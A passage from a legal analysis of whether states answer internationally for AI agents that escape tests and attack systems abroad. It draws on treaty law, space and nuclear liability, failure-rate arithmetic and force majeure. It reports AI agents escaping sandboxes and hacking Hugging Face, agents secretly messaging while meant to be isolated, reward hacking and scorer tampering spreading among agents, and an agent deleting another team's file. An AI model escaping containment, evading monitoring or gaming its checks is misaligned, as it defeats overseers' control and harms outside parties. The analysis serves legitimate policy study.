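Several of the convention's exceptions would matter in the hospital case. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defense. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Before July 2026, a government might have treated a sandboxed security test as exempt. That would be difficult now if the agents could attack a hospital.

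The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day, but signing did not make them parties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have agreed to be bound, and it binds only those that have agreed. China did not take part in the negotiations. State B can rely on the convention only if both governments are parties. Even then, the text provides for consultation and a conference of the parties, but no court to hear the dispute.

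### What a careful government could be expected to do

Even if State B persuaded a tribunal that State A owed due diligence, the tribunal would still have to decide what a careful government does about frontier AI, which has no equivalent of the discharge limits that helped the judges in *Pulp Mills*.

The tribunal would probably begin with what State A could foresee. Norway's position suggests a test under which a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known malware than for missing something sophisticated and new. In early July 2026, a government could still have argued that a mass escape of cooperating agents was outside anyone's experience. By October, the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute's incident and reports of an attack on an Australian government website had made it much harder to argue that another escape by a similar route would be unforeseeable.

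Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that tech leaders' warnings about AI's dangers make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. A claimant could also use such warnings as evidence, because a host state would find it hard to argue that it could not have known of a danger that the heads of its largest AI companies were describing in public.

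Due diligence would also cover testing and containment. Coco and Dias would have states assess AI systems from conception to deployment, including how they behave in unforeseen circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, they suggest that states avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older, rule-based programs. Taken literally, that would exclude every frontier model, and no major government follows it. A tribunal assessing whether State A acted reasonably is more likely to ask narrower questions, such as whether it required developers to keep hacking agents off the open internet, and whether anyone checked that the sandbox worked or watched the test while it ran. After its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute criticized its own handling of internet access and live monitoring.

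Incident reporting may matter more than either, because a state's liability can depend on what its officials knew. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June, but the law does not automatically treat a company's knowledge as the government's. A rule requiring developers to report escapes within a day or two would give officials the knowledge they need to act, and would make it much easier to prove that they had known. A government might prefer not to ask, to avoid liability, but ignorance offers limited protection where a state is also liable for what it should have known.

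Finally, a reporting rule that no one has ever enforced would be weak evidence of due diligence. The tribunal would ask whether State A had the legal power to stop a test and staff who could understand a report.

### European and American oversight as a yardstick

A tribunal could compare what State A does with what capable governments do. The most obvious comparisons are the European Union and the United States, which have taken different approaches.

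The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. For the most capable models, these include evaluating the models, reducing their risks, maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

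The American government relies on cooperation, backed by powers designed for other purposes. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice.

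If the United States were in State A's position, State B would first object that the US testing framework is voluntary. The *Alabama* arbitrators refused to excuse Britain for having weak laws, and the EU has shown that binding ones are possible. State B would add that the June withdrawal proves how much influence American officials have, since a government that can take two models off the market immediately could presumably also set conditions for testing hacking agents. Secrecy would make the defense harder, because a state can hardly rely on precautions that it will not describe. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

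The United States would answer that due diligence does not oblige every country to copy the strictest regulator. Early access and quick intervention may protect people better than a statute whose main enforcement powers are four months old. The reason for the June action would not matter much here, since a tribunal would judge objectively whether the measures were adequate. It would matter to the separate question of custom because, as McDonald's distinction implies, an intervention on policy grounds can be a real precaution without showing that the government felt legally bound to take it.

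The United States could also point to enforcement by its states, since the law of attribution treats their organs as organs of the United States. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The lawsuit is useful evidence of enforcement after the event, but State B would cite the allegation of foreseeability against the federal government.

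The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which weakens the European comparison and helps the American side. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* noted that some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' tests beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, State B cannot cite the Act as proof that careful governments regulate such tests. The American framework has a similar gap because it focuses on the weeks before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test that involved no customer or release date.

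A tribunal would therefore find two serious systems of oversight, both focused on a model's release, although the best-documented escapes happened during testing. State A could argue that it had met the standard of its time. State B's best reply would be that the standard changed in July 2026, once every government could read how the agents had escaped.

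## Which treaties hold states to a result, and why does it work there?

If an AI red line imposed an obligation of result, State B would not have to argue over what a careful government does. States have accepted such obligations in the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which supporters of AI red lines look to as precedents. These treaties contain some of the most absolute language in international law, but that language covers what governments themselves do. When the danger comes from a company or a cult, the treaties mostly require laws and preventive measures.

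### What the weapons treaties promise

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy the chemical weapons it owns and any located in a place under its jurisdiction or control. A state that breaks either promise is in breach even if it took care to comply. If a colonel fires a sarin shell against orders, the state is still in breach, because the colonel's act is attributed to it despite the disobedience.

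Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do (*Article VII National Implementation Measures*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). It must back this prohibition with criminal penalties and extend them to its nationals abroad. It must also set up a national authority and report its laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These are obligations to take specified steps, so a state that has taken them does not breach them if a chemist later breaks the criminal law.

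One clause in Article VII is harder to classify. Each party must "not permit in any place under its control" an activity that the treaty prohibits. This looks more like an obligation of conduct, because a government can hardly permit something it doesn't know about. In that respect it resembles the *Corfu Channel* duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of one's territory. The clause also comes under an opening line about adopting "the necessary measures", which is wording that fits an obligation of conduct. A claimant could still read the clause as a guarantee that the activity won't occur.

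The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same structure. Article I bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office, Article IV requires each party to take the national measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" these activities. The Bosnian Genocide case suggests that this is an obligation of conduct, although Article IV could be read strictly to mean that a state has not taken the necessary measures if somebody makes a weapon anyway. The duty in the genocide case was "to prevent" genocide, with no mention of measures, and it was still an obligation of conduct. A duty to take measures to prevent something can hardly be stricter than a duty to prevent it.

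The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, when Japan had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention for about a decade. (The cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway came in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force.) Another government could not have complained about the biological program under Article I, because the cult was not acting for Japan. It would have had to complain about Japan's lack of care under Article IV, by showing that Japan had left out some necessary measure.

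The wording of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), comes closest to a full guarantee. Each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. "Not to carry out" absolutely bans the state's own tests, and "to prohibit" requires a specified step. Whether "to prevent" guarantees a result mattered little in practice, because only governments could build a nuclear bomb in 1963, so a government could in effect meet that duty by not testing.

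The same treaty prohibits underground tests only if they cause radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state conducting them. This is purely an obligation of result, because breach depends on whether debris crosses the border, regardless of how carefully the engineers built the test shaft.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, returned to the more usual division of obligations. FAS's *Article III*, an analysis of the treaty's text, explains that each party must prohibit individuals and corporations from doing what the treaty forbids states to do.

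| Treaty | The state's own acts | Private acts | If a private group crosses the line despite proper precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | The state must "prohibit" and "prevent" them | Unclear, but only governments had the bomb |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Among other bans, no nuclear weapons in orbit and no weapons tests on the Moon | The state must authorize and supervise them, and bears responsibility for "national activities" | Breach, on the prevailing reading |
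| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never develop, make or keep the weapons | The state must take necessary measures to prohibit and prevent them | Probably no breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Never develop, make, keep or use the weapons, and destroy existing ones | The state must pass criminal laws and not permit prohibited activity in places it controls | Probably no breach |

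### Why states answer for private spacecraft

The Outer Space Treaty is the exception in the table. Under Article VI, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. According to Pedrazzi's *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (2008), the prevailing interpretation is that Article VI automatically attributes private space activities to the national state. That is a major departure from the general rules on attribution.

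Suppose a company in State A tests a weapon on the Moon, which Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Most lawyers read Article VI as making the test State A's own act even if no official directed it, so State A has broken the treaty however well it supervised the company. Article VI extends the absolute bans that other articles place on states to the companies those states host.

This rule came from a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States wanted to let them in. In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson cites two NASA lawyers of the time, who reported that negotiators took Article VI almost word for word from the Soviet draft. The American delegate asked only to replace "bodies corporate" with "entities". Two Soviet scholars later explained that each country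 could decide for itself whether to let companies into space, but other states would deal only with its government, which would be responsible for everything the companies did. The United States gave up little at the time, since private launches became common only decades later.

Some scholars reject the prevailing interpretation. Pedrazzi argued that a state is responsible only for authorizing and supervising private activity, and avoids responsibility if it proves that it did both properly. Curtis Schmeichel, whose 2010 book Nelson discusses, argues that "national activities" means activities of the nation, which would leave private missions under the ordinary attribution rules. Defenders of the usual view answer that this reading would make the article's reference to non-governmental entities pointless, because general law already holds a state responsible for companies it directs.

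Nelson expects the two readings to produce similar results in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids to the state, and if it fails to notice a forbidden activity, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. This holds in most cases, but not when a company hides a forbidden payload from a competent regulator. The state would then be in breach only on the prevailing reading. State practice gives that reading more support, since many states have passed laws that cover launches by their citizens abroad as well as launches from their territory. Pedrazzi points out, however, that governments may have passed such laws as a precaution, in case Article VI is read broadly.

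States can tolerate this exposure because they license launches. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state, and *Responsibility in Space Law* (Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar) explains that governments attach technical, financial and administrative conditions to their permission. A government can therefore examine the rocket, the payload and the company's finances before it takes on any risk, and refuse permission if it is not satisfied. It also has time for this review, since a rocket lifted off only about every 28 hours in 2025, according to Nelson, or a little over 300 times worldwide that year. Commercial providers account for about 70% of launches, so most of the risk that states carry under Article VI now comes from business.

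### Paying for damage without breaking a rule

A state can also accept strict liability for damage without promising that the damage will never happen. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) is the clearest example of states accepting such liability for themselves.

Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If a satellite damages another country's satellite in orbit, its launching state pays under Article III only if that state, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Pedrazzi relates the stricter rule to the innocence of the victims. People on the ground take no part in the launch, and the Convention excludes those who do, such as foreign guests whom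 the launching state has invited to watch from close by.

The term "launching state" includes any state that launches an object or pays for its launch, and any state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Several states can therefore be liable for one satellite, and the victim's government may claim the full amount from any of them. A launching state can reduce its liability for damage on the ground only by proving gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side, and it loses that defense if its own activity violated international law.

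Many commentators conclude that this liability does not depend on a wrongful act, although Pedrazzi notes that the view is far from unanimous. If they are right, a launching state can pay without admitting that it broke the law, and the victim does not need access to the launching state's engineering records. But the victim cannot demand an end to lawful launches, and can take countermeasures only if the launching state breaches some obligation, for example by refusing to pay what it owes. If States A and B had a similar treaty for AI break-ins, State A would pay for the hospital's two lost days, and nobody would have to decide whether its inspectors should have found the flaw in the sandbox.

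Pedrazzi warns that the fault rule in orbit may be very hard to apply to a collision, particularly one involving debris, because there are no clear standards of diligence for operating in space. Due diligence over AI also lacks clear standards.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. Debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and Canadian forces searched for it until October. All but two of the pieces they recovered were radioactive, some at lethal levels.

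The search cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 in its statement of claim, printed with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada claimed only the operation's extra costs, leaving out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Canada also left out the cost of American help, about $3 million.

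Because the Liability Convention imposed absolute liability, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor badly or carelessly lost control of the satellite. Canada still had to show damage, which was difficult because the debris had hurt nobody and destroyed nothing. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was "damage to property".

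Canada also alleged a breach, claiming that the satellite had violated its sovereignty by "the mere fact of the trespass". Schwartz and Berlin thought this argument extremely weak. Both governments had treated the crash as an accident, and Schwartz and Berlin doubted that general international law made a harmless accidental intrusion unlawful. They also thought the claim was incompatible with the Convention, which is about compensation for damage.

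On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement". The protocol did not acknowledge any liability. Canada received about half of what it had claimed and a little over a fifth of what it had spent.

Under the Convention, the two governments did not have to argue about Soviet diligence, but they still had to bargain over what counted as damage and how much to pay, and they took more than three years to settle. No court could impose a settlement, and a claims commission under the Convention can only make recommendations unless both sides agree in advance to be bound. No such commission has ever sat. The UN General Assembly later addressed the question of damage in its non-binding 1992 principles on nuclear power in space, which provide that compensation includes the costs of search and clean-up.

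### Making the operator pay

Nuclear power carries comparable risks, but governments assigned liability differently. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, a reactor's operator is liable for an accident without proof of fault. Victims bring all their claims against the operator, so they do not have to work out whether a designer or supplier was to blame. This arrangement is called channeling.

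*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers of funding in the Paris system for nuclear accidents: at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from national funds, and at least €300 million from the participating states together. Governments pay their share because they agreed in advance to fund it, even if they have breached no obligation. The United States had already adopted its own layered scheme in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors when the cost of one accident could exceed all their resources, and the federal government did not want to accept unlimited liability for a private industry.

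The International Law Commission spent almost three decades looking for a general rule on dangerous but lawful activities. It made liability a separate topic in 1978 because its work on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the project from 1997 to 2006, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. His predecessor, Julio Barboza, at first proposed making the state itself strictly liable. Critics objected that a state should not be strictly liable for activities that no rule prohibits.

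Developing countries also objected, fearing that they would be liable for risks they had no means of assessing. In 1984 gas from an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Barboza proposed holding a state liable only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy them either. By the mid-1990s he had moved strict liability to the operator and left the state liable only for failures of due diligence. A country that rents data centers to foreign AI developers could make the same objection today.

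Under Principle 4 of the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), a state should ensure that victims of transboundary damage can get prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance or another financial guarantee, and ensure that more money is available if these run out. The state need not pay the compensation itself. In its commentary, the Commission observed that states had accepted liability of their own "essentially in the case of outer space activities".

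The duty to prevent harm still applies alongside these principles. The Commission assumed that the state had met that duty, and it preserved any claim that the state had breached it. An injured state could therefore seek compensation from the operator and also bring a claim against the host state for failing to take due care. However, the principles are not binding, and they share the "physical consequences" limit of the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so State A could again argue that they don't cover a break-in by software.

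In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran asks how far such arrangements could work for AI. Tran favors a mix of strict liability, channeling, compensation funds and risk-sharing between countries, arguing that AI's opacity makes fault hard to prove and that many victims live in countries with weak courts and insurance markets. Tran calls the paper "conceptual and diagnostic", does not propose an institution, and doubts that rival powers would agree to binding rules.

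Tran also describes problems with borrowing from nuclear law. Governments would have to define an insurable "AI incident". Some harms, such as the slow effects of a biased system, have no clear date or victim. Public money could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds that few scholars therefore want the state to underwrite all losses, except where it is deeply involved in creating the risk or benefits directly from it.

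The most serious difficulty is deciding who the operator is. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company. But a small firm may build a medical chatbot on a free model from another country, and Tran considers it close to infeasible to choose one party in that chain to bear the liability. This is much less of a problem in the hospital case, where a single developer trained the agents, ran them and owned the sandbox. Channeling liability to one party seems practical for tests at large laboratories, even if it fails for products that many companies have modified.

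### What makes a result bearable

Governments have accepted the strictest obligations where they control the outcome themselves. A state can order its army to destroy its nerve gas, and it has little excuse if the army does not obey. Where private groups hold the means, as with germs and chemicals, the drafters required states to pass laws and take measures rather than guarantee a result. Barboza failed to win support for strict state liability, which shows how strongly governments resist answering for risks that others manage.

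Space law is the main case in which states agreed to be held to a result. A state can authorize space activity in advance instead of controlling it directly, and this works because the activity is easy to license. Few organizations can reach orbit, nobody can do it secretly, and each launch is a separate event that an official can approve or refuse. The nuclear test ban had even fewer actors to cover. When the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed on it in 1963, France was the only other country that had exploded a nuclear bomb.

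Other states also have to be able to detect a breach. The Soviet Union could hardly deny that Cosmos 954 was its satellite, because it had reported the launch to the UN and one of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering on it. North America's air defense command had also confirmed the re-entry. Breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention are harder to detect. Its ban is absolute, but it has no inspectors, and a laboratory growing anthrax for bombs looks much like one growing it for vaccines. After joining the convention, the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast germ weapons program for years.

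Supporters of strict AI red lines could reply that the rules partly create these conditions. States passed space licensing laws in part because Article VI exposed them to claims, and a strict rule on AI might likewise push governments to start licensing laboratories. This is partly right, but a licensing law can only create control over something officials are able to find and stop. They could already find and stop rockets in 1967, and they would need to be able to do the same with whatever an AI red line covered if it imposed a result.

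States may also have accepted strict liability in space because it has cost them little. According to Schwartz and Berlin, a 1979 newspaper count found at least 45 earlier cases of space debris landing in another country, and the only known casualty was a cow in Cuba. When the American space station Skylab fell on Australia that July, a NASA lawyer promised to pay anyone who could show that it had caused damage, but Australia never submitted a claim. As of September 2026, Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* still listed Cosmos 954 as the only case in which a state had formally invoked the treaty. Between July and September 2026, there were three public accounts of AI agents targeting outsiders' systems or software without being asked to. A host state that accepted the same terms for AI would have to expect claims much more often.

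## Can a state guarantee how AI systems behave?

Host states are likely to object that an obligation of result is impossible to meet. Developers cannot guarantee that their own agents will never misbehave, so a government that neither built nor runs those agents can hardly do so. The objection is technically correct but weaker as a legal argument, because a government can forbid an activity altogether and international law already has rules on impossibility.

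### Why rare failures add up

Call one agent's attempt at one task a run, and let p be the probability that a run crosses a red line. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all n of them stay within the line is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one crossing is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and a developer carries out a million runs, the chance of at least one crossing is about 63%. The average is one crossing per million runs, but some sets of a million runs have two or three, and about 37% have none.

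| Chance of a crossing in one run | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs | 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

When failures are rare, the chance of at least one crossing depends almost entirely on p, the chance of a crossing in a single run, multiplied by n, the number of runs. If a developer makes its agents a hundred times safer and then runs them a hundred times as often, State A's risk is about the same as before. To keep the chance of a crossing below 1% over 100 million runs, p would have to be below one in 10 billion.

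Testing can hardly confirm rates that low. After n runs without a crossing, testers can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. They would need three million such runs to support a claim of one in a million, and 30 billion for one in 10 billion. Even then, the results would apply to real use only if it resembled the tests.

The formula counts "at least one" crossing because the first one breaches an obligation of result. States can instead define a wrong as a series of acts, as they did with apartheid, which is a system of discrimination rather than a single act. Under Article 15 of the ILC Articles, such a breach occurs only once enough acts have accumulated, and it then dates from the first act. A ban on mass surveillance by AI could work this way. This approach would suit hospital break-ins badly, because most governments in State B's position would not sign a treaty that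 tolerated the first few.

### When agents fail together

Real runs are not independent, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model working in the same flawed sandbox. Suppose the million runs consist of 1,000 batches of 1,000 agents, and either every agent in a batch crosses the line or none does. If p for any single run is still one in a million, the chance of any crossing falls to about 0.1%, because there are only 1,000 independent occasions for it. But any crossing would involve at least 1,000 agents at once. State A is therefore much less likely to be in breach in a given year, while State B faces a small chance of losing many hospitals on the same day.

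That example keeps p fixed, but p can rise if agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating on a task spreads among agents, with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

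Cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into a hospital, but the results suggest that a developer who tests agents one at a time will underestimate what a group may do. METR found that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been exchanging messages when they were supposed to be isolated.

### What the cheating figures measure

There is no reliable public estimate of p for any red line. The closest figures concern reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task instead of doing the task properly. NIST, the American standards agency, links the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results and so can teach it unintended ways of getting the reward.

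In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). That is almost 80 times Astra's rate.

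The individual figures are rough. Faisal notes that the testers repeated each variant only five times, and that the 4.1% measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could reasonably be anything from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point could explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

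The gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce misbehavior, so State A can demand improvement from those with poor results. But even the best rate on the list is 0.8%, which is 8,000 times one in a million.

However, cheating in a test does not itself cross a red line. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a test's permitted scope or breaks its rules. Often the model tampers with a scorer, which harms only the people who rely on the score. In one of the new tests, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a problem for the company concerned, but it gives State B no reason to complain. If a treaty made every such cheat a breach, every host state would be in breach almost immediately, so none would sign it.

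Grave harm also seems much rarer than misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* rates 3.4% of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents as severe and about 79% as negligible or minor. These complaints cannot give a value for p, because nobody has verified them, an AI model labeled them, and the number of runs that produced no complaint is unknown.

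State A should still care about cheating, because the attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to fool a scorer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI has warned the consequences could get worse as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

### After a developer publishes the weights

A government's power over a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access, it can record what users do, close accounts, correct a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. State A can order it to do any of these things. Once the developer offers the weights for download, it has none of these controls over the downloaded copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without telling the developer, retrain it to weaken its safeguards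 and pass it on. Even if the developer publishes a better version, it cannot make people delete the old one.

Once a model's weights are published, State A can neither limit nor count the runs, and users who modify the model also change p. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models in the December tests cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Two models outside that group did worse, so publishing the weights does not by itself explain a poor result. But a developer that has not published its weights can still withdraw a model that performs badly.

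Publishing a model's weights also makes it unclear which state should be held responsible. Suppose a developer in State A publishes the weights, a user in State C runs a copy on rented servers in State D, and the agents break into the hospital in State B. State A has jurisdiction over the developer, State C can punish the user, and State D has jurisdiction over the computers. If State A had promised a result for every model its companies built, it would risk being held responsible for as long as anyone kept a copy, perhaps long after the developer had closed. State A can act effectively only before publication, and it may not get that chance if a thief copies the weights.

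### Could State A simply ban the activity?

Supporters of strict red lines have a good answer to the arithmetic, which is that State A can set n to zero. If it bans tests of hacking agents and enforces the ban, no agents from such a test will enter State B's hospital. On this view, a government that says it cannot keep the promise is unwilling to do what keeping it requires. States do make such promises. In its commentary on reparation, the International Law Commission mentioned closed fishing seasons and emission limits, and observed that states may accept "immediate and unconditional commitments" in their mutual long-term interest.

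The harm depends on how much State A has to ban. If it banned tests of hacking agents, developers and governments would know less about which models are dangerous, and defenders would lose a way to find flaws before attackers do. Banning every model that can hack would do far more harm. An agent breaks into systems with much the same skills that make it a useful programmer, so the ban would remove many of the best models from ordinary work.

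State A could also allow the tests but require barriers. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one run in 1,000, and the sandbox fails in one attempt in 1,000. Then p is one in a million, and a million runs again carry a 63% chance of an escape. A second barrier with the same failure rate would reduce p to one in a billion and the chance over a million runs to 0.1%, but only if the barriers fail independently. An agent that finds an administrator's password may get through both, and can pass the password on to other agents. A monitor that blocks harmful actions would add another barrier. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

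Host states can reply that banning an activity does not guarantee that it will stop. Every government bans murder, but none could guarantee a year without a murder. A ban comes close to a guarantee only where officials can see the activity and stop it, as they can with rocket launches. Large AI laboratories roughly meet that condition because they need large data centers, but people running downloaded models at home do not. To find them all, State A would have to search private computers on a scale that would be very hard to reconcile with its human rights obligations.

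The argument that State A can simply ban the activity is convincing for tests at large laboratories but not for private use. Supporters could say that a ban on private use is also possible and only more burdensome to enforce. But if a government can keep its promise only by searching people's homes, it is nearly accurate to call the promise impossible to keep.

A guarantee can also be a promise to bear the consequences of a failure, rather than a prediction that none will occur. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan promises that the bank will get its money even if the friend doesn't repay it. Similarly, State A could accept that crossings will happen and promise to answer for them. The promise would then make sense even if crossings were very likely, though State A should expect claims. However, a breach normally exposes a state to countermeasures as well as claims for compensation, and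 parties would soon stop respecting a treaty they expected to breach every year. The International Law Commission noted that states are free to agree that a breach will have only particular consequences. If they limited the consequences to payment, the promise would be hard to distinguish from strict liability.

### Force majeure

Suppose State A promised a result and the agents reached the hospital anyway. State A might still plead force majeure under Article 23. When the Commission drafted this excuse in the 1970s, it explained that "no person is required to do the impossible". An irresistible force or an unforeseen event must have made performance impossible; as in the *Rainbow Warrior* case, difficulty is not enough. The excuse also fails if the state's own neglect caused the situation.

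States have accepted the excuse when bad weather forced a government aircraft into foreign airspace. It also protected Greece after enemy action destroyed a French company's lighthouse that Greece had requisitioned in 1915. Closer to the hospital case is a 1906 accident in the Chinese harbor of Chefoo, where a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice fatally wounded an officer on a passing American ship. The United States agreed that this was an accident but argued that it was avoidable, because the French officers in charge had kept firing when the ship came into the line of fire. The United States obtained reparation. State B could make much the same argument about a security test that officials allowed to continue after agents had left the sandbox.

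An AI failure that experts had warned about could hardly count as an unforeseen event. The Commission's commentary requires that the event be neither foreseen "nor of an easily foreseeable kind", so it would not help State A that nobody had predicted the date, the hospital or the particular software flaw. Governments have published such warnings. Taylor and colleagues, writing for a British government body, state that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development. The treaty would be even better evidence that the failure was foreseeable, because a state that has signed a red line against break-ins by AI agents cannot easily claim that it never foresaw one.

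State A could reply that people have issued so many broad warnings about AI that almost any failure is covered by one of them. This argument has some merit, because the kind of event must be *easily* foreseeable. A tribunal might treat an escape through a familiar type of flaw differently from one that depended on a discovery no human had made. After the incidents of 2026, though, fewer escapes will depend on such a discovery.

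An irresistible force, unlike an unforeseen event, can be expected. A system that nobody could shut down after it escaped might well qualify. But State A would also have to show that keeping its promise had been materially impossible, and if it could have stopped the developer earlier, it had a choice. Force majeure will therefore almost always fail where State A could have banned the activity and enforced the ban. The plea is more plausible if someone secretly ran a model whose weights a foreign developer had published, although no court has ruled on a similar case.

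A state that helped cause a situation loses the excuse for that reason only if its role was substantial. A government that licensed a test in good faith does not lose the excuse merely because, in hindsight, it might have refused, as long as the license did not make the event any less unforeseen.

The last exclusion applies if the state "has assumed the risk of that situation occurring". State B could argue that a state assumes this risk by accepting an obligation of result, since the Commission wrote that force majeure should not excuse a state that has undertaken to prevent the particular situation. State A could answer that no state could then plead force majeure for breaking a promise to prevent something. But a state needs the excuse most when it has made such a promise, because a careful state does not breach a due diligence obligation. The Commission also required the assumption of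 risk to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed. If the treaty says only that break-ins must not occur, State A probably has the better argument. Governments that want host states to bear even unforeseeable risks would have to say so in the treaty.

### Necessity

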